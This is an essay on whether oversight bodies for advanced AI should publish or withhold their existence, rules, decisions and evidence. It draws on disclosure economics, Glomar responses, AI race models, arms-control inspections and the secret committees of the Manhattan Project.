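# Whether oversight bodies for advanced AI should be public or confidential

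## What an oversight body can publish and what it can withhold

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) keep some of their research secret, which raises the question of whether the bodies that oversee it must also work in secret. An oversight body here means any board, committee, court, agency or outside reviewer whose job is to check an AI project and advise, constrain or stop it. Governments faced the same problem before AI and answered it in different ways. Some committees that advised on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, were themselves secret. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance is publicly known but keeps many of its rulings secret.

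According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced AI models, especially those used only internally. This is partly because disclosure can give away trade secrets, and partly because some AI research carries an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a working method for making a nerve agent.

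Most of what AI companies withhold is confidential, meaning they keep it back by choice, contract or policy. Classified information falls under a government's formal security rules, with legal penalties for disclosure. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) presents the Atomic Energy Act, the US law on nuclear secrets, as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, even research done outside government.

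### The parts of an oversight body

Suppose a company called Norbury is secretly training a model to design medicines. The model could also design poisons, so a five-person committee must approve each stage of the work. Norbury has at least eight separate decisions to make about what to tell the public.

| Part of the body | What it covers | What Norbury could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That there is a body at all | A safety committee reviews all unreleased models |
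| Mandate and powers | What it reviews and what it can order | It can halt any project, and the chief executive cannot overrule it |
| Members | Who they are and who appointed them | Five names, two of them company staff |
| Rules and thresholds | The standards it applies | Work stops if a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon |
| Procedures | How it meets, hears people and votes | Four members make a quorum, and a majority decides |
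| Decisions | What it approved, refused or changed | It heard nine requests last year and refused two |
| Reasons | Why it decided as it did | It refused one request because safeguards had failed a test |
| Evidence | The material it examined | Test scores, model outputs and design documents |

Norbury could publish the information in the first seven rows without explaining how its model works, because only the evidence consists largely of the research itself. It could name the members but withhold their votes, or report each decision without names.

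Information about an oversight body can reveal something about the project it oversees. A toxicologist on the list of members hints at the subject, and a run of approvals hints at progress. The existence of a committee that Norbury set up for this one project would reveal the project, while a standing committee for all its projects would not. Norbury could also make the project public while keeping the oversight confidential, by releasing the model and publishing every technical detail without mentioning that two of the five members had voted against release.

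Real boards combine publication and confidentiality in different ways. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Its bylaws set out the voting rules. The board circulates minutes to its members within a week and does not release them, but it has sometimes let reporters into meetings. The ethics board of Axon, a maker of police equipment, published two annual reports. A government can also run a publicly known process under unpublished rules, as the United States did with its review of frontier models in 2026.

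An oversight body can also choose who sees each part. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which combine public transparency with further detail for "trusted actors" such as a developer's home government. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting to governments on capabilities, incidents and hardware, because a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Researchers might get access in a secure setting, as they do with sensitive personal data held by statistical agencies. An item withheld from the public may therefore still reach someone with the power to object, but people who do not see it will draw their own conclusions from its absence.

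### Openness about research and openness about governance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction for AI projects as a whole in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He wrote that openness is "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions". A project can be open about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and he reached different conclusions about different forms of openness.

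Bostrom's main worry about sharing science and source code is that it would make the race between developers closer. If they all have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader's margin shrinks. He imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A developer far ahead has time for this, but one with rivals close behind may have to skip the work or lose the lead to a less careful one.

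He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not spill over too much into other forms of openness. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare but may also spur the AI race.

The paper calls openness about values, goals and governance structures "generally welcome" because it should favour projects whose aims many people find attractive and might also build trust between competitors. A developer that expects to gain something from a rival's success has less motive to cut corners on safety to win.

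This argument about trust gives a public oversight body fairly weak support. Bostrom calls his whole analysis tentative, and his paragraph does not separate a body's mandate from its membership, decisions or evidence. The argument fits some of these much better than others. A binding rule on sharing benefits could reassure a rival more than a committee's minutes would. Bostrom also sets a condition, that a project can open one dimension without revealing much about the rest. An oversight body could easily meet that condition when publishing a voting rule, but would find it very hard to meet when publishing a file of test results.

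### Arguments for a confidential body

The most obvious reason for confidentiality is that an oversight body's minutes, budgets and decisions may reveal that a project exists and roughly how far along it is. A competitor or a foreign government that learns this may speed up its own work.

An oversight body also has reason to withhold hazardous details. A committee that judges whether a model can help build a weapon may have to read the instructions the model produced, and publishing them would do the damage the committee exists to prevent. This argument supports withholding the evidence and any reasons that quote it, but it has little bearing on whether to publish the committee members' names.

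Privacy may also improve discussion, because members who expect their words to be made public could be slower to admit doubt, change their minds or criticise a colleague's project.

Keeping membership secret also protects members from pressure. Employees petitioned against two members of Google's external AI council, and the company closed it one week after announcing it. But Schuett and colleagues conclude that members should be chosen more carefully, and on that reading publicity exposed a bad selection early.

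The last of the usual arguments for secrecy is that it prevents gaming, but it helps only if the oversight body hides its tests from developers as well as the public. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that releasing information about a public agency's AI system might let people game it. The same could happen with an oversight body's thresholds, since a developer that knows the exact test can train its model to pass. Developers have the strongest motive to do this, and they usually have to know the rules in order to follow them, so hiding the rules from the public alone doesn't remove the risk.

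Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the computer security field's position on secrecy back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy steals the design. They grant that hiding a design can slow an attacker down, but they object to depending on it. By the same reasoning, an oversight threshold that works only while it is secret is probably weak.

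### Arguments against a confidential body

A body that works in secret gets no correction from outside. Bostrom thinks such correction matters more for safety than for performance, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on what their systems can do but much less on whether they are safe, which leaves room for wishful thinking. Hall and colleagues report that security researchers came to rely on "many eyes" to find flaws. They add that open code helps only if people study it and developers fix the flaws found.

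Disclosure can also fail because nobody can judge what it reveals. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) contrasts frontier AI with COMPAS, a criminal sentencing tool whose workings are a trade secret. Forced disclosure could solve that problem for COMPAS, but overseers may be unable to evaluate a frontier system even with full access. This limits what an oversight body can achieve by publishing its evidence, but it is less of a problem for a mandate or a voting record, which a journalist can understand.

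Capture happens when overseers come to serve the people they oversee. Boards inside a company are especially vulnerable because they depend on good relations with management and their members have little protection if they give unwelcome advice. If a board's decisions are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether it approves every request.

Even accurate oversight needs legitimacy, because people who cannot opt out of a technology have a claim to know that somebody checks it and under what rules. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that sound procedures can generate trust while the AI system stays opaque. If so, that is a reason to publish procedures, especially when the research has to stay secret.

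A company can also abolish a secret body without the public noticing. Schuett and colleagues point out that senior management can disband an internal board at will. When Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, nine of the eleven members resigned in public. Members of a secret board could not publicly explain a resignation without revealing that the board existed.

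A hidden body cannot reassure rivals, who may assume that a competitor has no safeguards at all, but it is uncertain how much disclosure would help. Steven Aftergood (2013) recounts in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* that the United States revealed the size of its nuclear stockpile, 5,113 warheads, in May 2010, partly in the hope that Russia and China would follow. Russia did not, and the United States went back to classifying the current figure. The case is only a loose guide, because it concerned weapons rather than safeguards and the aim was to obtain disclosures in return, but it is some evidence against expecting openness to spread by example.

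### Secrecy for security and secrecy for convenience

Aftergood, who directed the Project on Government Secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, accepts that some secrecy protects security. His examples include the identities of intelligence sources, the details of current military operations and the designs of advanced weapons. Other secrecy, he argues, serves the bureaucratic or political interests of the people who impose it, who can use it to avoid controversy, gain political advantage, conceal misconduct or shut out critics. Aftergood's *If in Doubt, Classify* (2008) lists the harms: officials can depart from the law or from sound policy without detection, overseers waste their energy on disputes over access, and the public loses the chance to argue about policy.

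The two kinds are hard for outsiders to tell apart because officials justify both the same way. US rules let an official classify information if its release could "reasonably" cause damage to national security, and they define damage simply as harm.

The US government published its total intelligence budget for 1997 and 1998. When Aftergood sued for the 1999 figures, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, swore that disclosure would damage national security, partly because a change in the requested sum would show foreign governments how the US government rated its own programmes. A court accepted this. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks argued that publishing the total would help free the intelligence agencies from the Pentagon's control over their money, and intelligence leaders later came to support disclosure.

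Aftergood attributes the reversal to self-interest. He was a party to the dispute, and Congress had also required disclosure in 2007, so the reversal may have had other causes. But the supposed danger to security was plainly not the only deciding factor.

A second reader with access to the material and different interests does seem to separate the two kinds of secrecy. Since 1996 a US panel of officials from several departments has heard appeals against refusals to declassify documents. By 2011 it had overruled the agencies and released 24 percent of the disputed documents in full and another 40 percent in part. Courts, which tend to defer to the executive on national security, almost never overruled agencies in this way. The percentages cover only documents that somebody appealed over, most of them decades old, so they do not measure secrecy in general. They do show that officials with the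 same clearances often disagree about what needs protecting.

In 1995, the US Department of Energy, which controls nuclear weapons information, tried a more systematic way of deciding what to keep secret. Fifty experts spent a year going through thousands of topics in its classification guides. They had to justify each secret by "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security". They concluded that the department should declassify hundreds of categories, including the production history of plutonium, and guard certain others more closely, a policy known as "high fences around narrow areas". The department invited public comment at every stage, from choosing the issues to reviewing the draft recommendations, even though much of the information was still classified.

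## What outsiders can infer from disclosure and from silence

The experts who reviewed the Energy Department's secrets had to judge what each one would reveal if released. An oversight body must also consider what people will infer from its silence. For example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States had a bomb project because certain physics papers had stopped appearing.

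### Bayes' rule in three examples

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It starts from a prior, the probability that somebody assigned to a claim before seeing the evidence. It then needs two more figures: how often the evidence turns up when the claim is true, and how often it turns up when the claim is false. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

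$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

The denominator is the probability of seeing the evidence, and the numerator is the part of that probability that comes from cases where the claim is true. If the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, the estimate does not change. The figures in the examples below are illustrative.

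The first worry is that an oversight body's existence could reveal a secret project. Suppose that 10% of large AI developers have a dangerous secret project. Of those that do, 80% set up a special body to oversee it, and 20% of the others set one up anyway. Among 1,000 developers, 100 have a dangerous project and 80 of these have a body. Of the other 900, 180 have a body. An outsider who discovers that a developer has a body should therefore raise the estimated probability that it has a dangerous project from 10% to 80 in 260, or about 31%.

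If the law requires every large developer to have an oversight body, discovering that a developer has one leaves the estimate at 10%. A widespread custom has much the same effect. If 60% of the harmless developers had a body, discovering one would raise the estimate only to about 13%. For the same reason, a standing committee for all projects reveals much less than a committee for one.

Outsiders can also draw very different conclusions from the same discovery, depending on how likely they already thought a dangerous project was. A foreign intelligence service that had put the chance at 50% would raise it to 80% after finding a special oversight body.

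In the second example, everyone knows the body exists, but its terms are unpublished. Suppose half of all publicly known bodies are sound, meaning that they have real power and use it, and that 90% of the sound ones publish their terms, against 30% of the weak ones. Out of 100 sound bodies and 100 weak ones, 10 sound and 70 weak bodies would stay silent, so silence lowers the estimated chance that a body is sound from 50% to 12.5%. Outsiders who suspected that Anthropic's trust was powerless reasoned similarly. Publishing the terms would raise the estimate only to 75%, because some weak bodies publish too.

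Now suppose the law forbids all 200 oversight bodies from publishing their terms, and half of them are sound. Outsiders who know about the ban will still estimate a 50% chance that any given body is sound. Anyone who has not heard of it will treat the silence as a bad sign, so the bodies have good reason to publicise the ban.

### Why silence should unravel

The second example assumed that a few sound bodies keep their terms private. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom asked why anyone with good news would withhold it. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it, and found that buyers' suspicion should push almost all of them to disclose it.

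Suppose an auditor has given five oversight bodies ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each body can publish its rating or keep quiet, but cannot publish a false one, and each wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible.

1. If all five keep quiet, outsiders assume the average rating, 3, for each. The bodies rated 4 and 5 can do better by publishing.
2. The silent bodies now have ratings of 1, 2 and 3, so outsiders assume a 2. The body rated 3 publishes.
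3. For the two that remain, outsiders assume 1.5, and the body rated 2 publishes.
4. Only the worst body is still silent, and outsiders can work out its rating anyway.

Economists call this unraveling. If it worked perfectly, disclosure laws for AI oversight bodies would be almost pointless, because all but the worst would publish voluntarily.

One reason the inference from silence can fail is that publishing can do harm. Suppose the terms hint at a secret project, and the harm from revealing this is equivalent to losing 1.2 rating points. The bodies rated 4 and 5 still publish. The body rated 3 would net only 1.8 by publishing, so it stays silent and lets outsiders assume it is a 2. Outsiders then cannot distinguish this mediocre body from the two bad ones, rated 1 and 2, which are also silent.

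Unraveling also depends on claims that outsiders can check. Without the auditor, the body rated 1 could claim to deserve a 5, and outsiders would have no reason to believe any body's claim. A company's statement that its committee can halt any project is not much more credible unless people can read the bylaws or have seen the committee use that power.

The argument weakens further if outsiders doubt that there is anything to disclose. Suppose the auditor has rated only half of a large group of bodies, and the rest are of average quality. A silent body might then be unrated rather than bad. Outsiders assume a rating of about 2.6 for any silent body, so the bodies rated 1 and 2 look better if they stay silent. A committee that nobody has heard of benefits in a similar way, since outsiders don't know that it has any terms to publish.

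Even when these conditions hold, somebody has to read the silence sceptically. Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether people do in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one.

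Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so unraveling was far from complete. Senders who expected receivers to be lenient withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers assumed the withheld numbers were better than they were, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

A weak oversight body could benefit from the same leniency toward silence. The public seldom gets feedback on oversight, because a body's quality may become visible only after an accident. A foreign intelligence service would probably be much more suspicious than a laboratory volunteer, so a company's silence might alarm its rivals without troubling its customers.

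### Refusing to confirm or deny

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request federal records, subject to listed exemptions. When a request concerns secrets, an agency may give a Glomar response, which refuses to confirm or deny that the records exist. The response is meant to keep outsiders from inferring anything from it. The name comes from a 1976 case about a ship, the *Glomar Explorer*, in which a court let the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) refuse to say whether it had any records on the subject.

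The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld a more recent refusal in *James Connell, III v. CIA* (2024). Connell, a lawyer for a Guantanamo Bay detainee, had read in a 2014 Senate report that his client and 13 others remained under the CIA's "operational control" after their transfer to the military base. When he asked for records about this, the CIA released two documents with parts blacked out, withheld a third, and would neither confirm nor deny that it had more.

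The agency argued that confirming or denying the records' existence would expose something about its priorities, capabilities and relationships with other agencies. Confirming it would point to an activity, and denying it would let an adversary rule that activity out. The court found this plausible, and added that an item that looks trivial to most people can matter to someone piecing together a larger picture. Naming a toxicologist on a committee's membership list creates the same problem.

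The Senate's use of the phrase made no difference. The court held that only the agency itself, or someone with authority over it such as the president, can officially acknowledge a secret, because a statement from anyone else leaves room for doubt. Once an agency has acknowledged that the records exist, a Glomar response no longer works. In a 2013 case, the same court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any interest in drone strikes, because the president, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's own director had all made public statements about them.

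A Glomar response works only if the agency also gives it when there is nothing to hide. Suppose an agency gets 100 questions about rumoured programmes, 20 of which are real. If it refuses to answer all 100, each refusal leaves the chance that the programme is real at 20%. If it truthfully denies 60 of the false rumours, it refuses to answer 40 questions, half of which concern real programmes. If it denies all 80 false rumours, every refusal reveals a real programme. Refusing therefore has to be a general practice, and the CIA told the court that it generally neither confirms nor denies specific intelligence collection activities.

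To apply this policy consistently to its committees, Norbury, the imaginary company with a secret medicines project, would have to refuse to comment even in years when it had no secret committee. It could never deny a false rumour, because even an honest denial would make its next refusal look suspicious.

Judge Douglas Ginsburg's concurring opinion in the Connell case describes less drastic ways for an agency to refuse a request for records. The agency can admit that it has records but decline to number or describe them, though the court permits this only in unusual circumstances and with a particularly persuasive sworn statement. More commonly, it lists the documents it is withholding and explains which exemption covers each. An oversight body could similarly publish a list of its decisions, with a reason for every omission. People would then know how much was missing and could at least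 argue about the reasons.

### Information in a race

The danger discussed so far is that outsiders will form an opinion of a developer that is wrong, or one that is correct but inconvenient for the developer. Rivals may also respond to what they learn by cutting back on safety to win.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

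A success is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to a loser, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 1$, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Putting two teams and two sets of values into the model's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | High enmity, capability dominates ($e = 1$, $\mu = 3$) | Lower enmity, risk-taking dominates ($e = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.5$) |
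|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability only | 15% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 30% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns. Armstrong and his co-authors thought such ignorance was fairly realistic at the time, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It is much less realistic now that developers can compare their models on public tests.

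Comparing the other two rows, private and public capabilities, is more useful. When capabilities are private, only a weak team gambles, and it can win only if its opponent is weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong leader will also gamble if it sees a rival close behind, which is the more common situation in the first column. Publicity helps in the second column because, with less enmity, a smaller visible gap is enough to make the trailing team stop competing. Armstrong and colleagues call the general pattern a "curse of too much information", but note that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

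Their model leaves out luck. The higher score always wins, which makes a tiny lead worth a great deal of risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption by adding a measure of decisiveness, $m$. A team with score $k_i$ beats one with score $k_j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

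where $e$ is now the mathematical constant. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when $m$ is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 10.

When the model includes luck, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the paper's main simulation, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at $m = 6$. Below that, a team gains too little from cutting corners to justify the danger, and a team that can see it is far behind has little reason to try. The paper concludes that openness about capabilities helps early on, when progress is uncertain, and that privacy is safer near the finish.

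Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing long-range missiles "like sausages", but his government offered no proof. The US Air Force privately believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, was a real demonstration by a close rival, and it also set off a race. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

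The cases fit the model well but do not test it, because rivals could have held back from racing South Africa for many reasons besides ignorance. Emery-Xu and colleagues also take the information available to each side as given, whereas an AI developer can choose what to disclose, and outsiders can draw inferences from that choice.

### Capability and restraint

Both models vary what rivals know about each other's capability. Neither lets a team bind itself to a safety level and prove it, though an oversight body might make this possible. A small addition to the 2013 model shows that this difference matters.

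Suppose two teams have capabilities of 2.0 and 1.8, both figures are public, and enmity is at its maximum. In the model, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap, 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Now suppose an oversight body that both teams trust holds the second team to full safety, which lowers that team's score to 0.8. The leader can then choose full safety too, score 1.0 and still win, which removes the danger without anyone learning anything new about either team's capability.

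Binding only the leader works less well. The leader would again score 1.0, and the second team could beat it by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. The chance of disaster would fall to a little over 20%, but the leader would lose the race, so it has no reason to accept oversight that doesn't also bind its rival.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company is more likely to develop AI carefully if it trusts others to do the same and would lose little if they did not. Their recommendations include opening more of AI development to appropriate oversight.

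An oversight body can publish some evidence of restraint without revealing much about capability. For example, it could publish a rule that Norbury must stop work when its safeguards fail. A notice that the committee had stopped work because a model had designed a new nerve agent would also show restraint, but it would reveal to every rival what Norbury can now do.

### Inspections that reveal too much

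A published rule will not reassure a rival who thinks the developer ignores it. The rival needs some way to check that the developer follows the rule, and checking can expose what the developer wants to protect.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the conflict between detecting cheating and protecting military secrets has prevented most arms control agreements. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and another can respond with war or with weapons of its own. A deal would leave both better off, but it lasts only if inspections are likely enough to catch cheating and don't reveal so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, and then no deal is possible.

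Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and outsiders were never convinced that it had given up its weapons of mass destruction. They argue that Iraq had no such weapons left to hide, but feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow its government. On this account, Iraq thought it too dangerous to prove that it had disarmed, and the resulting doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Outsiders who took the obstruction as evidence of weapons had underestimated how often a government without them would obstruct inspections.

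Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the largest warships, which governments could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. Coe and Vaynman estimate that these three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the evidence for the trade-off is not limited to a few unusual cases. The trade-off may not be the whole explanation, though. According to a New Books Network summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible.

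For AI, the trade-off is most severe for evidence, because an inspector who wants to confirm that a model's safeguards work will probably have to see what the model can do. A neutral inspector might help. *Brokerage in the Black Box* suggests that countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India could certify AI systems when the United States and China cannot verify each other's capabilities or commitments. The inspector could share its verdict and keep the evidence confidential, if both sides trusted it not to leak.

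Sometimes a government wants its rivals to know about a capability. In 2008 the Senate Armed Services Committee complained in its *Report 110-335 on National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2009* that almost everything about a new US cyber security initiative was classified, even though one of its aims was to deter attacks. The committee pointed out that nuclear deterrence had depended on each side knowing roughly what the other's weapons could do and when the other would use them. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Cyber Security Initiative is Too Secret, SASC Says*, likened this secrecy to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine deters nobody because its owners have kept it secret.

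The Cold War powers made it known that they had nuclear weapons but kept the designs secret. An AI inspectorate could do something similar. Developers would have to know that it could detect a model trained in secret and what the penalty would be, but not how the detection worked.

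## The Manhattan Project: oversight committees whose existence was secret

The US government hid the committees in charge of the Manhattan Project along with the project itself. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, points to a March 1942 note in which President Franklin Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy". Officials came to read this as an order to hide even the project's existence.

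### Who sat on the committees

| Body | Members | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Top Policy Group, from 1941 | Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant | Approved the expansion of the research and its transfer to the Army |
| Military Policy Committee, from September 1942 | Bush as chairman, with Conant as his alternate, General W. D. Styer and Admiral W. R. Purnell | Planned production and military use, and reported to the Top Policy Group |
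| Interim Committee, 1945 | Stimson as chairman, with George Harrison as his alternate, James Byrnes, Ralph Bard, William Clayton, Bush, Conant and Karl Compton | Advised on using the bomb and on controlling atomic energy after the war |
| Scientific panel of the Interim Committee | The physicists Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton | Advised the committee, including on alternatives to bombing a city |

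The first two bodies ran the project more than they checked it. Bush chaired the Military Policy Committee and belonged to the group that received its reports. General Leslie Groves, who managed the project for the Army, sat with the committee as its executive officer. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's history of the project, says that creating the committee put everything under the control of Bush, Conant, Groves and the two officers.

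The committee did consider safety. In its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), it doubted that the planned site in Tennessee was far enough from other people for the large plutonium reactors. It also mentioned a very slight chance of an accident that would kill everything over a large area, and asked the president to let the government take on the contractors' liability. The reactors were built instead at Hanford, an isolated site in Washington State. People who lived nearby could not weigh the risk because the plant's purpose was secret.

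The Interim Committee came closest to independent oversight, but it started late. In April 1945, before it had met, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". According to the notes of its 31 May meeting in Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), a collection of declassified documents, the members agreed that the best target was a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. They advised using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Historians still dispute whether President Harry Truman, who took office that April, actually decided to use the bomb or let existing plans go ahead.

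All these bodies became public on 6 August 1945, the day the United States announced the bombing of Hiroshima. In *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*, Stimson (1945) named each one and listed its members. He described the Interim Committee's job as planning the control of atomic energy after the war, and left out its most important decision, which was to recommend bombing Japan without warning. He set out that recommendation in *Harper's* magazine in 1947, while defending the bombings against critics. Historians could not work properly from the original records until the 1960s.

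### How Congress paid for the bomb

Wellerstein writes that the project's leaders feared Congress. Congress could have stopped the American bomb by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate, while Germany probably could not have stopped it just by learning about the project.

At first the project used money that Congress had approved for Army engineering in general. At the end of 1942 the Military Policy Committee estimated the total cost at about $400 million and recommended asking Congress for $315 million of it early the next year. But the project's leaders managed without asking until 1944. By then they needed at least $600 million for a single year, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

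On 18 February 1944 Stimson, Bush and Marshall met the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the House leaders of both parties. They explained the cost and how destructive the bomb might be. Four senators heard much the same in June. All seven legislators agreed to get the money through committee without revealing what it was for.

The project's money went into the military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". The reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, went through the floor debates in both houses and found that nobody asked about it. The historian Barton Bernstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), complained that her original article contained errors and that most of its findings were already known. But Edmondson agrees with the government's account on the central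 point, that most members accepted their leaders' word that the work was secret and necessary.

In June 1943 a Senate committee under Truman, then a senator known for exposing waste in defence contracts, began asking about land purchases for the Hanford plant. According to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, a US Energy Department history, Groves had Stimson intervene. Stimson told Truman by telephone that the plant was part of a very important secret development, and Truman said he needed to hear no more. He learned the full story on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. The Smyth Report says that he had been aware of the project "and its magnitude" as a senator. Both accounts can be true if he knew that the project was large but not what it was.

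Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that he had heard the project involved "breaking down the atom", and threatened to oppose the funds and air the rumours publicly. Stimson and a colleague of Engel's on the appropriations committee talked him out of it by promising him a visit. In May, Groves showed Engel and four other House members around the Tennessee site for two days, and they came back ready to support the budget. By then the project had spent most of the $1.95 billion it would cost by the end of June.

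Stimson wrote in his statement that eminent scientists and industrialists had reviewed key parts of the work because Congress could not follow the spending closely. One such review, in November 1942, suggests that the reviewers were competent but not very independent. Two of the five engineers appointed to it had sat on the project's own planning board, though one of these two fell ill and took no part. The other three came from DuPont, the chemical company that went on to build and run Hanford. The reviewers did criticise the project, saying that one of the three main production methods was not practical at its current capacity. But the project had chosen both the reviewers and their question, which was how to manufacture the material, and nobody outside could object to either choice.

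### The Franck Report

Bush had hoped that the Military Policy Committee would give scientists better access to decisions, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In June 1945, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tested that access. Arthur Compton had told them what the Interim Committee had concluded, and a small committee led by the physicist James Franck wrote a reply.

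The Franck Report, dated 11 June, argued that other countries might have atomic bombs within ten years and that the United States, with its people and industry packed into a few cities, would be especially vulnerable to them. The country's safety would then depend on an international agreement, which a surprise attack on Japan would make harder to reach. The report recommended first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited area.

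Franck took the report to Washington the next day. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with one of Stimson's assistants. In an attached note, Compton wrote that the report left out the lives the bomb would probably save. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. On 16 June the scientific panel, which included Compton, reported that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and five days later the Interim Committee agreed.

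The scientists' argument therefore got no further than the panel, which rejected it. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall", because nobody in Washington ever replied. A later petition against using the bomb collected 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 in Tennessee, but neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima.

People with higher standing did reach top officials. Bush and Conant warned Stimson in September 1944 that the American lead would not last and that the world would need international inspection. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made a similar case for openness to Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in person, but persuaded neither. Better access might not have changed the decision in June 1945 either. But the Chicago scientists had no way to press their case except through officials,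 since a public argument about whether to warn Japan would itself have been a warning. The public first saw the report in May 1946, with parts censored.

### What outsiders worked out

Georgy Flyorov had no access to the American bomb program but inferred that it existed. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no American papers on fission, and the leading researchers in the field seemed to have stopped publishing. In April he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union should start too.

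American scientists had created this gap themselves. From April 1940, a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most of them to withhold papers on uranium fission. The missing papers revealed the secrecy to Flyorov, who knew how much such an active field should be publishing. However, Soviet spies had already obtained British documents on a uranium bomb in 1941, so it is hard to say how much difference his letter made.

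US wartime censors advised the project to let newspapers near its Tennessee and Washington sites print some local news, since a complete blackout would attract more attention. Yet in June 1943 they asked every editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy, uranium, plutonium and several other elements, which was itself a strong hint. In early 1945, seven visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Alarmed security officers looked for a leak, but the scientists said they had deduced what was going on.

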